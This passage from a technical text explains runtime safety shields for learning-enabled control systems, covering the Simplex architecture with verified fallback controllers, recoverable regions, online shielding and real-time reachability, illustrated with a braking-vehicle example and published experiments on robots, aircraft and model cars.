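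That need arises because the agent can discover how slippery a tile is only by stepping on it. A robot that can inspect places from a distance can explore even while its shield blocks unknown places. Corsi and colleagues assume that the robot's dynamics are known and only the map is missing. Their shield treats every part of the map beyond sensor range as unsafe. This restricts the robot less than one might expect, because distant obstacles hardly affect what it can safely do now. As the robot moves, its sensors reveal which of the blocked places are free and which contain obstacles that the shield was already avoiding. The area in which it can move safely grows without the robot ever having to enter an unknown place to find out whether it is dangerous.

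## Handing control to a verified fallback controller

Blocking and allowing rely only on what the abstraction has proven. Engineers often also have a simple controller that brakes, levels the wings or switches off a pump, and that has been proven to keep the system safe when it takes over in certain states. A shield can use such a controller as a fallback. The shield lets the agent act while the fallback could still take over safely, and hands over control just before it no longer could.

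### The Simplex architecture

The standard design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. An unverified high-performance controller, such as a learning agent, normally runs the system. A fallback controller is proven to keep the system safe from every state in its recoverable region. A decision module checks each action the unverified controller proposes, and passes control to the fallback if the action could take the system out of that region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds its runtime safety layer on Simplex because the architecture limits what a learned controller may do without requiring anyone to verify that controller.

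The agent can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes this case and gives the general algorithm.

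Let R be the recoverable region and β(s) the action that the fallback takes in state s. As before, post(s, a) is the set of states that can follow action a, whatever the disturbance. R must contain no unsafe state, and post(s, β(s)) must lie inside R for every s in R. When the agent proposes action a, the decision module carries out

a, if post(s, a) lies inside R

β(s), otherwise.

A run that starts in R never leaves it. The module accepts the agent's action only if the check shows that the next state will be in R, and otherwise the fallback keeps the next state in R. This holds for any agent, even one that is untrained, faulty or hostile.

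The module has to check the state one step ahead. At distance 4 with speed 2, the vehicle can still stop before the wall, so a module that checks only the current state would let the agent pick speed 3, which makes a crash unavoidable. If the model is right, the module doesn't need to check further ahead, because membership in R already covers all later steps.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to carry out the check. If the model is deterministic, the module can simulate one step. If several outcomes are possible, it can compute the set of states reachable in one step. It can also shrink R in advance by the largest change possible in one step, and switch as soon as the current state is outside the smaller region. The last method needs no prediction at runtime, but it excludes usable states near the edge of R.

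The disturbances must include the actions of other agents. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every robot in a group its own decision module. Each module switches to the robot's fallback controller early enough to allow for the worst actions that the robot and its neighbours could take in the next step. The fallback controllers of two neighbouring robots split the work of avoiding a collision equally, so each can act without information about the other's next action.

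### A proven fallback proves the state winning

If a fallback is proven safe from a state, it is a winning strategy from that state, so the same proof shows that the state is winning. Every state in the recoverable region is therefore winning, even if the abstraction has left it undetermined.

Handing over control is sound only inside the recoverable region. In a losing state, no controller can guarantee safety, including the fallback. In an undetermined state outside the region, the fallback may work, but handing over control adds no guarantee. A fallback controller is verified only for a particular set of states, so its proof does not apply when it starts outside that set.

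The pair of distances {2,3} at speed 3 shows the difference. From distance 3, full braking takes the vehicle to distance 1 at speed 2, then to distance 0 at speed 1, where it stops. From distance 2, the vehicle hits the wall even under full braking. A designer who lets the agent enter this pair because "the brakes will take over" takes the same risk as one who allows undetermined states. Braking may still be the most sensible response for a vehicle that is already there, but that does not settle whether the shield should have let it in.

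A fallback controller's long record of success can justify an estimate of the risk of using it outside its proven region, but it can't make the shield sound. A sound shield must keep the system safe under the worst disturbance the model permits, and past runs may never have included that disturbance.

### Joining the two regions

A shield can combine the proofs from the abstraction and the fallback. Let M be the set of concrete states in the must-winning region and R the recoverable region. The must computation establishes that M is a controlled invariant set, and R is one because the fallback's action from any state in R leads back into R. Their union is therefore also a controlled invariant set.

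To prove this, take any state in M ∪ R. It is safe, because all states in M and in R are safe. If it lies in M, the controller can ensure that the next state is in M, and therefore in M ∪ R. If it lies in R, the fallback ensures that the next state is in R, and therefore also in M ∪ R. In the notation of the safety game, enlarging the target of cpre can only enlarge the result, so

M ⊆ T ∩ cpre(M) ⊆ T ∩ cpre(M ∪ R)

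and the same holds for R. Together these give M ∪ R ⊆ T ∩ cpre(M ∪ R), which is the definition of a controlled invariant set. The true winning region contains every such set, so it also contains the union.

The shield may therefore permit any action whose possible results all lie in M ∪ R, even if some lie in M and others in R. The agent may cross between the regions any number of times. The same argument applies to any number of fallbacks. Intersections lack this property, so combining several shields could leave a robot without a permitted action.

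*SafeSpace* (2026) uses this fact about unions to combine several backup controllers. Its controllers choose commands that satisfy inequalities, called barrier conditions, belonging to the different safe sets. Even when each inequality can be satisfied on its own, there may be no command that satisfies them all. A shield that only tests whether the next state lies in the union avoids this problem.

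### Fewer blocked moves for the braking vehicle

Suppose the vehicle's fallback is full braking, and engineers have certified it only for speeds up to 2. The fallback's recoverable region has 23 states: all distances at speeds 0 and 1, and distances 1 to 7 at speed 2. The must-winning region has 26 states, including four at speed 3, which the certificate doesn't cover. But one recoverable state, distance 1 at speed 2, is outside the must-winning region.

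Adding this state unblocks both moves that lead to it, from distance 3 at speed 1 or 2. Two needlessly blocked moves remain, both leading to distance 3 at speed 3. The shield can unblock these by taking one backward step from the enlarged set, adding every safe state from which the controller can force the next state into the set. From distance 3 at speed 3, slowing to speed 2 leads to distance 1, which is now in the set.

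| Region used by the shield | States | Needlessly blocked moves |
|---|---|---|
| Must-winning region | 26 | 4 |
| Must-winning and recoverable regions | 27 | 2 |
| The same after one backward step | 28 | 0 |

The last row is the true winning region. By the second row, a vehicle at rest at distance 6 can again reach the wall safely in four moves, instead of the five that blocking required.

A backward step always preserves soundness because, from each added state, the controller can enter a set that it already has a strategy for staying in. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a version for continuous systems that covers many steps at once. It enlarges a small controlled invariant set by adding all states from which a backup controller reaches that set within a fixed time without breaking a safety constraint. The enlarged set is also controlled invariant. *Generalizations of Backup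 Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that the controller that brings the system into the small set need not be the one that keeps it there. The fallback therefore doesn't need a safe set of its own to stay in, as long as it safely reaches the must-winning region.

Unlike the must computation, a series of backward steps can stop at any time, because the set is sound at the start and stays sound after every step. But backward steps may never find the whole winning region, because they add only states from which the controller can force its way into the starting set. They miss any state from which the controller can stay safe forever only by remaining outside that set. The vehicle has no such states, because it can brake to a standstill from every winning state.

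The gain also depends on how the shield stores its results. Distance 1 at speed 2 shares an abstract state with distance 0 at speed 2, which is losing. A shield that keeps one list of actions per abstract state has to treat the two the same, so it gains nothing from the fallback's certificate. To benefit, it has to check whether the exact state is in R, or refine the abstraction along the boundary of R.

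### One imposed action or a choice of safe ones

If a Simplex module and a shield use the same region, they accept the same actions but respond differently when they reject one. The Simplex module carries out the fallback's action, whereas a shield can let the agent take any action that keeps the vehicle in the region. Suppose the vehicle is at distance 4 with speed 2, and the agent chooses speed 3. A Simplex module with a full-braking fallback imposes speed 1, whereas a shield would let the agent choose between speeds 1 and 2.

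In practice the regions usually differ as well. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a Simplex module needs a region that is invariant under one particular fallback, while a filter that searches over all actions needs only a controlled invariant set. For the vehicle, full braking can save every state that any controller could save. If the vehicle could also steer around the obstacle, swerving would save some states that a braking fallback could not.

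Engineers can test a single fallback manoeuvre thoroughly, run it on modest hardware and explain it to the people it affects. The F-16 system always uses the same roll and pull-up, which matches what pilots learn in training. Its designers also gave not interfering priority over preventing collisions, which proved critical to the system's acceptance. They counted an intervention as acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work. One pilot indicated that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Users might also switch off a shield with a small recoverable region, even if every intervention is sound.

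*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediate design. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the violated constraints to the learned controller, which then proposes another action. The fallback takes over only if the safety layer rejects that action too. The proof assumes that the system starts in a set of states within which the fallback can keep it. For the guarantee to last beyond the next step, the constraints on the learned controller's actions must also require the system to stay in this set.

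Learning also depends on whether the agent trains on the fallback's action or on its own rejected one. Phan and colleagues trained agents to balance an inverted pendulum. In one version, they replaced any action that would leave the recoverable region with the fallback's action, and used the replacement as the training example. In the other, they kept the agent's proposed action as the example, with a large penalty, and used the fallback only to end the attempt safely. They then tested each agent from 1,000 starting states, ending a test when the agent first proposed an action that would leave the recoverable region. The agents trained on replacements failed all 1,000 tests, and the penalised agents failed none. Using random safe actions as replacements instead of the fallback's did not help.

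An agent that never learns which of its proposals were rejected will keep making them. A decision module would still have kept the pendulum safe, but the fallback controller would have been in control much of the time.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control until someone switches the agent back on. The vehicle at distance 4 with speed 2 therefore brakes to a stop at distance 3 and stays there, which is safe but keeps it from reaching its destination.

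The opposite extreme is to return control as soon as the agent proposes an acceptable action. Suppose the agent always asks for one unit more speed. From distance 4 with speed 2, the fallback slows the vehicle to speed 1, the module accepts the agent's next request for speed 2, and the fallback then has to brake again. Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering. It can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant, but the vehicle stays safe under any pattern of switching if the module checks every action against a truly invariant region.

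A common remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. Phan and colleagues used this rule for a small rover that steers around obstacles. Its fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s², so the braking distance from its top speed of 0.8 m/s is 0.2 metres. After adding the required clearance and a small allowance for gaps between the sensors, a state at top speed is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The agent regains control only when all obstacles are at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for several steps before another switch could be needed. Mehmood and colleagues also make the return condition stricter, with a threshold several times the one for switching to the fallback.

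Phan and colleagues also propose a rule in which the module simulates the agent for a number of steps and returns control to it if none of its actions would trigger another switch. This rule can end an intervention early when the agent is heading away from danger.

Returning control makes more sense if the agent has improved in the meantime. In Neural Simplex, the agent continues to propose actions while the fallback is in charge. The system doesn't carry them out, but simulates their effects, penalises those that would leave the recoverable region and retrains the agent on the results. In 10,000 runs with the rover, the fallback had to step in 456 times, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the agent without the fallback from 1,000 starting points:

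| Outcome | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the agent had failed. Eight failures remained, so the decision module is still needed. Its guarantee holds before, during and after retraining because the proof does not depend on the agent.

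Another way to limit switching is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback keeps control. The idea comes from the theory of switched systems, where alternating quickly between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system. A dwell time gives the fallback time to settle the system before the agent regains control. It can also reduce performance, as a study of a delivery robot shows.

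### A recoverable region estimated by simulation

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path along a pavement. The agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback controller is limited to 0.5 m/s and uses pure pursuit, a simple method that steers toward a point a fixed distance ahead on the path.

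They estimated the recoverable region by simulating the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. In the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. It can move at most 0.05 metres in one control period, so they set the switching limit at 0.631 metres. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the duration of the slowest recovery.

They then ran eight controllers 30 times on each of two simulated tracks, for 480 runs in total. To provoke failures, they included an agent whose training they had stopped early. Alone, this agent strayed up to 2.875 metres from the path. Under the Simplex controller, its largest deviation was 0.936 metres, so it never broke the 1-metre rule.

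However, the robot exceeded the predicted bound of 0.681 metres by more than a third. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns on the square track, which created worse situations than the random paths in the simulations. The estimated region was not proven recoverable, and the robot stayed within 1 metre only because the estimate happened to leave a wide margin. Even a million simulations can't replace a proof over all disturbances, because they can leave out cases such as the track's right-angled corners.

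The Simplex controller also slowed the agent on the square track. Alone, the fully trained agent averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 metres. Under the Simplex controller it averaged 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the fallback alone, which averaged 0.490 m/s. At that speed, each dwell time covers about six metres of a 70-metre track with many corners. On a smoothly curving track, the Simplex controller hardly reduced the agent's speed.

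### Several fallbacks and a region that fits the path ahead

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a follow-up study by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), replaces the simulated region with a certified one and tries to enlarge it. It first finds a small ellipsoid around the path, containing only states from which the fallback provably converges. It then divides the surrounding states into cells and computes an enclosure of all possible trajectories from each cell under the fallback. A cell counts as recoverable if its enclosure stays within 1 metre of the path and ends up inside the ellipsoid. If a cell fails, the algorithm splits it and tries again, up to a fixed depth.

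A single region valid for every possible path would be small, because a state that is harmless before a left turn may be dangerous before a right turn. The method therefore certifies a separate region for each narrow range of path curvature. At runtime, the module checks the path ahead and requires the state to lie in every region whose curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery. The intersection of these regions is larger than the intersection of the regions for all curvatures.

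The method also certifies several fallbacks and accepts the agent's action if any one of them could recover from the predicted state. The controller chooses the fallback but the path determines the curvature, so the combined region is a union over fallbacks and an intersection over curvatures.

The intersection needs more care than the union. The paper states that the guarantee also holds when the curvature changes during a recovery, but the separate proofs don't establish this by themselves. A state may lie in both the left-turn and right-turn regions, but following the left turn may take the robot to a state outside the right-turn region. If the path then bends right, neither proof covers what happens next. A complete argument would have to analyse recoveries that pass through both curvatures.

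Jäger and colleagues certified 24 configurations of the fallback, taking about 100 minutes for each on a laptop, and selected two. In simulations that matched the model exactly, they reversed the agent's steering for three seconds and measured how far the robot was from the path when the fallback took over. This distance averaged 0.406 metres with one fallback alone, 0.392 metres with the other alone, and 0.439 metres with both, so the agent kept control slightly longer when both were available. In 1,000 runs for each setting, the robot never strayed more than 1 metre from the path. The agent regained control as soon as the robot entered the ellipsoid, so no dwell time was necessary.

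Over 81,749 control cycles on the physical robot, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within the 50-millisecond control period. It is fast because it only has to look up precomputed cells, whereas methods that compute reachable sets at runtime may not finish in time. The longest decision took almost 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues say this gap needs further analysis before anyone can guarantee the timing.

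The one-step check failed on the real robot. The model left out wheel slip and delays in the motors, so the robot did not go where the module predicted. Jäger and colleagues responded by making the module predict further ahead. On circular tracks with injected faults, they measured these deviations across all fallbacks and curvatures:

| Prediction | Largest deviation from the path | Within 1 metre? |
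|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | no |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m | no |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | no |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | yes |

At 10 steps, each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, and the violations occurred only when the module could switch between the two. In a final test on an urban route, with 12 steps, the module kept a neural network trained on human driving within 0.42 metres of the path and intervened briefly about once per run.

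The longer prediction is a safety margin that Jäger and colleagues tuned by experiment, and it isn't part of the proof. Predicting one step ahead would have been enough if the set of disturbances had been correct. They propose adding slip, delays and acceleration limits to the certified model, which would restore the proof but would probably shrink the recoverable region.

### Using a shield only where the policy is unproven

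A proof about the agent, rather than about the fallback controller as in Simplex, can also save computing time. A full shield checks every action, even where the agent would never choose a dangerous one. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) therefore verify the trained neural network in advance and switch the shield on only where they can't prove the network safe.

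The method divides the network's possible inputs into regions. A sampling algorithm quickly estimates which regions are safe, and a slower verification program then checks those regions exhaustively. If it finds a single input that leads to an unsafe action, the whole region counts as unsafe. Because there can be about 60,000 unsafe regions, the method merges them into larger groups. These groups may include some safe inputs, which adds time but doesn't reduce safety, because it only makes the shield switch on more often.

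They tested the method on five agents in each of two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent crosses a two-dimensional space with obstacles. In Mapless Navigation, a robot crosses an unknown area using only its own sensors. The five Particle World agents had no collisions in 100 trials, yet verification found inputs for which each of them would act unsafely. The table shows how long an episode took to compute compared with one without a shield:

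| Task | Time with a full shield | Share of steps with the guided shield active | Time with the guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

In Particle World, verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped verification to save time and relied on the sampling algorithm alone. The robot therefore ran without a shield in regions that were only probably safe, so the savings in the second row lack the full guarantee. The largest savings in the study are all in that row, including those for the agent that needed its shield for only 1% of steps.

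The guided shield gives the agent no more freedom than the full shield, because it skips only checks the agent would have passed. To preserve the shield's guarantee, the verification must prove the same property the shield enforces. If it proves only that the next action causes no immediate collision, the agent could still enter a state from which a later collision is unavoidable. The proof also applies to only one fixed network, so further training invalidates it, whereas a Simplex module can supervise an agent that changes at every step.

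## Refining or proving safety at runtime

Blocking, allowing and handing over control all rely on proofs that engineers finish before the system starts. A shield can also continue the analysis while the system runs, working only on the undetermined states that the agent tries to enter. An abstraction may leave millions of states undetermined, but if the agent tries to enter only a hundred of them, the shield has to analyze only those hundred. However, the shield starts each analysis when the agent is about to act, so it may not finish in time.

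### The deadline rule

Let P be the set of concrete states that the shield has proven winning so far. P starts as the must-winning region, plus the recoverable region if there is a fallback controller. In each state s of a run, the shield works as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action a.
2. If post(s, a) lies inside P, the shield permits a at once. If post(s, a) contains a proven losing state, the shield rejects a at once.
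3. Otherwise at least one possible successor is undetermined, and the shield tries to prove it winning. It can split the abstract state that contains the successor, or compute all states reachable from the successor under a known controller.
4. If a proof arrives before the deadline, the shield adds the newly proven states to P. It permits a if post(s, a) now lies inside P.
5. If the deadline comes first, or the attempt fails, the shield uses a default, which is an action it already knew to keep the next state in P.

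Safety follows by induction. Before each step, P is a controlled invariant set that contains s, so a default exists. A successful proof enlarges P to another controlled invariant set. The shield then carries out either the default or an action whose results all lie in P, so the next state is in P in both cases.

This argument doesn't depend on how many proofs succeed or how long they take. If every attempt times out, the shield behaves like a blocking shield or a Simplex module, depending on its default. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the default, and the runtime proofs only let the shield permit more actions. If a shield instead permitted the action on a timeout, its guarantee would hold only if every proof finished in time. Whenever one was late, the shield would be no safer than one that allows undetermined states.

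The rule has a much smaller timing requirement, which is that the shield must always finish looking up its default before the deadline. It should therefore have the default ready before it starts the proof. It must also discard unfinished proofs, because an interrupted "must" computation can still contain losing states. The proof has to cover the whole future, not just the next move.

### What an answer costs

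The braking vehicle shows why nobody can predict how long it will take to prove a state safe or unsafe. Its undetermined pairs are distances {0,1} at speed 2 and distances {2,3} at speed 3.

Suppose the vehicle is at distance 3 with speed 2, and the agent wants to hold its speed. The next state would be distance 1 at speed 2, which is paired with distance 0. One split separates the two distances. From distance 1 the vehicle can slow to speed 1 and reach distance 0 at that speed, a must-winning state, so the shield permits the action.

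At distance 6 and speed 3, holding speed leads to distance 3 at speed 3. The only safe move from that state leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which is still undetermined, so the shield has to split the speed-2 pair first, as in the refinement loop.

| Distance and speed | Next state if the agent holds its speed | Splits needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at speed 2 | distance 1, speed 2 | 1 | winning |
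| 2 at speed 2 | distance 0, speed 2 | 1 | losing |
| 6 at speed 3 | distance 3, speed 3 | 2 | winning |
| 5 at speed 3 | distance 2, speed 3 | 2 | losing |

After both splits, the shield permits all 54 safe moves and none of the 4 unsafe ones.

When a shield starts work on an undetermined successor, it has no count of the other undetermined states that the answer depends on. The amount of computation also changes with the agent's history, since only one split remains if the agent has already triggered the first. On an infinite model, the computation may have no limit. In the earlier example of a deviation that doubles in every step, a shield without a deadline would go on splitting forever while trying to prove a deviation of zero safe.

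A proof that follows a known controller takes a more predictable amount of computation. To check a successor, the shield can simulate full braking until the vehicle reaches a state in P. This takes one move from distance 1 at speed 2 and two moves from distance 3 at speed 3, and a designer can cap the number of moves. However, a failed attempt shows only that this controller doesn't work, whereas splitting eventually classifies every state of a finite model as safe or unsafe.

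Research on controller synthesis offers ways to refine only part of the state space. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) uses several grids of different coarseness. It computes a finer grid's transitions during synthesis, and only in regions the algorithm has to explore at that precision. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* extends this to tasks in which the controller must also reach a goal. For these tasks, the algorithm refines only the frontier, which consists of cells that might contain smaller cells from which the controller can reach the current winning region within a chosen number of steps.

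Both methods run at design time and try to find a controller for as many states as possible. A shield at runtime can skip even more work. For example, if the agent never chooses speed 3, the shield never has to split the speed-3 pair.

### Keeping the answers

Verdicts remain valid after splitting, so the shield can store and reuse them. Even if a proof finishes too late for the current action, the shield can add the result to P and permit the same action next time.

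*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the recoverable region of a Simplex system. When the agent proposes an action that would take the system out of the region, the method slightly enlarges the set of predicted next states so that one proof also covers nearby states. It then computes where the fallback controller would take the system, one control cycle at a time. The proof succeeds if all the states reached in some cycle lie in the existing region or in the sets computed for earlier cycles. It fails if an unsafe state is reachable or if a fixed number of cycles passes without a result.

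When an attempt succeeds, the shield adds the computed sets to the region. The larger region is still invariant under the fallback because every added state leads either into the old region or to another added state.

Tests of the method used a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. The fallback was to steer to the centre of the road and stop. The first lap needed many proofs, but the number settled at about 40 per lap. It didn't fall to zero within ten laps, because the car never started a lap in exactly the same position as before.

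The amount of enlargement also affects how often the fallback intervenes. In a test of 15,000 control cycles, the smallest enlargement led to 2,945 successful proofs and 123 fallback interventions. An enlargement four times as large needed only 803 successful proofs, but the fallback intervened 268 times because more of the proof attempts failed.

On a desktop computer, a proof took less than a second, while checking whether a state was already in the region took about 10 milliseconds. Many control systems can't wait a second for each decision. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore suggest running the proofs in the background or offline if the hardware is too slow. The fallback takes over in the meantime, and the system uses the enlarged region once the proof is ready.

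Their method can also repair the fallback. If the fallback is unsafe from some state, the method searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region, verifies it and adds it to the fallback's rules. Repair makes the method much slower, and simulating ten laps with it took 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 hours on Silverstone, so they recommend repairing the fallback in a simulator before deployment.

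A stored verdict is valid only while the model stays the same. If an engineer corrects the braking distance, or an obstacle appears that the model didn't include, the shield has to discard or recheck the affected verdicts.

### Computing between decisions

Some agents have time between decisions, such as a service robot that doesn't have to choose its next action until it reaches the end of a corridor. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) introduced online shielding in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*. The shield uses the time before the next decision to evaluate every action that will be available, and the agent can then choose among the acceptable ones. The paper contrasts this with model predictive shielding, which checks online whether the agent's policy remains safe and switches to a separate safe policy if it doesn't.

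*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) gives a longer account with more experiments. As soon as the agent enters a corridor, the shield builds a small model of the near future. The model includes all the ways other moving agents could behave in the meantime, with a probability for each. For every action available at the next decision point, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. It blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one, which always remains available.

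If another agent makes a decision before the robot arrives, the shield can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty. This can be quick, because the shield can reuse earlier results. An action found to have zero risk still has zero risk, because it is safe within the horizon whatever the other agents do.

The fixed number of steps, or horizon, keeps the calculation small but weakens the result. A state that is safe for k steps may still be losing, as in a must computation that stops after k rounds. For the braking vehicle, a lookahead of two moves would permit holding speed 3 at distance 5. The vehicle would survive two moves and crash on the third. A lookahead of three moves finds every losing state, but a designer can know this only by analysing the whole game. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may reach a state where every action is dangerous. They recommend a horizon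 longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points.

The method's computing time also has no upper bound. Könighofer and colleagues therefore restrict it to settings where the agent can do something else, such as wait, if the shield hasn't finished. Waiting is then the default action in the deadline rule, so it has to be safe. A robot can usually stop at the end of a corridor, but a vehicle moving at speed 3 can't stop in one move. Another moving agent may also run into the robot while it waits.

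Online shielding was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or to cut off its opponent. The agent can change direction only at crossings, and the shield is meant to keep it from colliding with the other snake or its own body. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, all calculations took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Computing time grew exponentially with the horizon, while the length of the snakes made little difference. In an earlier study of a similar game, computing a shield in advance took about 6 hours with a horizon of only 10 steps.

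With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent never lost a training game to a collision. It later won 96 of 100 games with the shield, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54.

Another experiment suggests that acting without the shield after a timeout would be particularly risky for agents that trained with one. Könighofer and colleagues rewarded a neural-network agent for cutting off its opponent, and then tested different versions of it in 1,000 games each:

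| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |

The shielded agents had learned to play well only while something else prevented their collisions. Penalising blocked actions helped, but didn't close the gap.

### Storing a proven plan

If waiting isn't safe, the shield needs another default. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield that stores a complete plan for this purpose. Ordinary Simplex needs a fallback controller verified in advance, but Black-Box Simplex can use one that is unverified or even wrong, because its decision module checks each plan the controller produces.

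At each step, the agent proposes a command, and the fallback controller builds a candidate plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety. The decision module accepts the candidate only if it is permanently safe, meaning that under all disturbances in the model, the system satisfies its constraints throughout the plan and while repeating the last command forever afterwards. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the candidate fails or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan. Either way, it carries out the first command of the current plan and stores the rest.

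Suppose the braking vehicle is at distance 6 with speed 3, and its stored plan is to drive at speeds 2, 1 and 0. The agent proposes speed 3, and the fallback controller supplies the plan 3, 2, 1, 0. This would take the vehicle to distances 3, 1, 0 and 0, where it stops safely. If the module confirms this in time, the vehicle moves at speed 3 and keeps 2, 1, 0 as its plan. If not, it slows to speed 2 and keeps 1, 0. The vehicle is safe in both cases, and neither requires determining which abstract states are winning.

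Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. By the safety theorem, the system stays safe whatever the agent and the fallback controller do, if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only such plans. The proof is again by induction, which works because after the first step of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state.

The transparency theorem gives conditions under which the agent always keeps control. Each of the agent's commands must lead to a state from which a permanently safe plan exists. The fallback controller must find a permanently safe plan that begins with the agent's command whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every such plan. The theorem rules out the trivial design that is safe because it rejects everything.

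With disturbances, the first condition requires one fixed plan that works for every possible disturbance. If the right plan depends on which disturbance occurs, no fixed plan beginning with the agent's command is safe, so the module will reject the command even though it may be harmless. Because a stored list of commands can't correct for disturbances the way a controller that reacts to the current state can, the set of states the system might reach grows over time.

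Mehmood and colleagues first tested the architecture on simulated robots that start on a circle and must swap sides while staying at least 1.7 units apart. To weaken both controllers, they limited the number of calculation steps. With 7 robots, the fallback controller once proposed a plan in which two paths would eventually cross. The module rejected it, and the stored plan brought the robots safely out of the circle. With 12 robots, the module used a stored plan 10 times. All robots still reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units.

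These robots choose a new command every 0.3 seconds. When Mehmood and colleagues added uncertain sensor readings or disturbances to the 7-robot case, computing the reachable states took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. That leaves plenty of time before the next command, but the robots' motion is linear, which makes it unusually easy to analyse.

The second test used a detailed model of F-16 aircraft with 16 state variables each. All the aircraft start on a large circle and fly toward its centre. A set of neural networks, derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, tells them when to turn. Black-Box Simplex used the same networks to produce its plans, with a required separation of 1,500 feet:

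| Number of aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone violated even the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on needlessly wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let these aircraft fly closer to their intended straight lines, so the runtime check improved both safety and freedom of action in these tests.

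A plan for the aircraft must end with all of them flying nearly level and every pair moving apart. If they then keep flying straight at constant speed, no pair will get closer again. The squared distance between two such aircraft is a quadratic function of time that curves upward or is constant, so once it starts to grow it never shrinks.

The F-16 results assume that the aircraft follow the model exactly, because the module checked each plan with a single simulation that included no disturbances. It is also unclear whether the largest case could run in real time. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system chose new commands every 2 seconds. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight between commands, while the aircraft need almost two minutes to cross the circle. Late checks wouldn't cause a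 collision, but the aircraft might spend much of the flight following old plans.

### Computing reachable sets against the clock

A shield can also limit how long its calculation takes by making it interruptible. This approach goes back to *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, a 2014 conference paper by Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015). They combined regions computed in advance with reachable sets computed at runtime, and proved that the combination keeps a Simplex system safe. For an inverted pendulum whose motor has limited force, the region where the agent could operate was 227% larger than with the earlier approach.

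The algorithm covers all possible future states with a chain of boxes, one for each short time step. The boxes may also include states that the system can't reach, so the algorithm can raise a false alarm, but it can't miss a danger that the model includes. If time remains, the algorithm repeats the calculation with steps half as long, which makes the boxes fit more tightly. The result of any completed pass is sound, so running out of time only makes the result less precise. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses the same procedure for groups of agents.

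*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) measured how well this works on one-tenth-scale model racing cars. The car chooses a command 20 times per second. The algorithm normally has 25 milliseconds to compute where that command could take the car over the next second. If any box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a fallback controller takes over. Before each new pass, the algorithm estimates whether it can finish in time by assuming the pass will take twice as long as the previous one.

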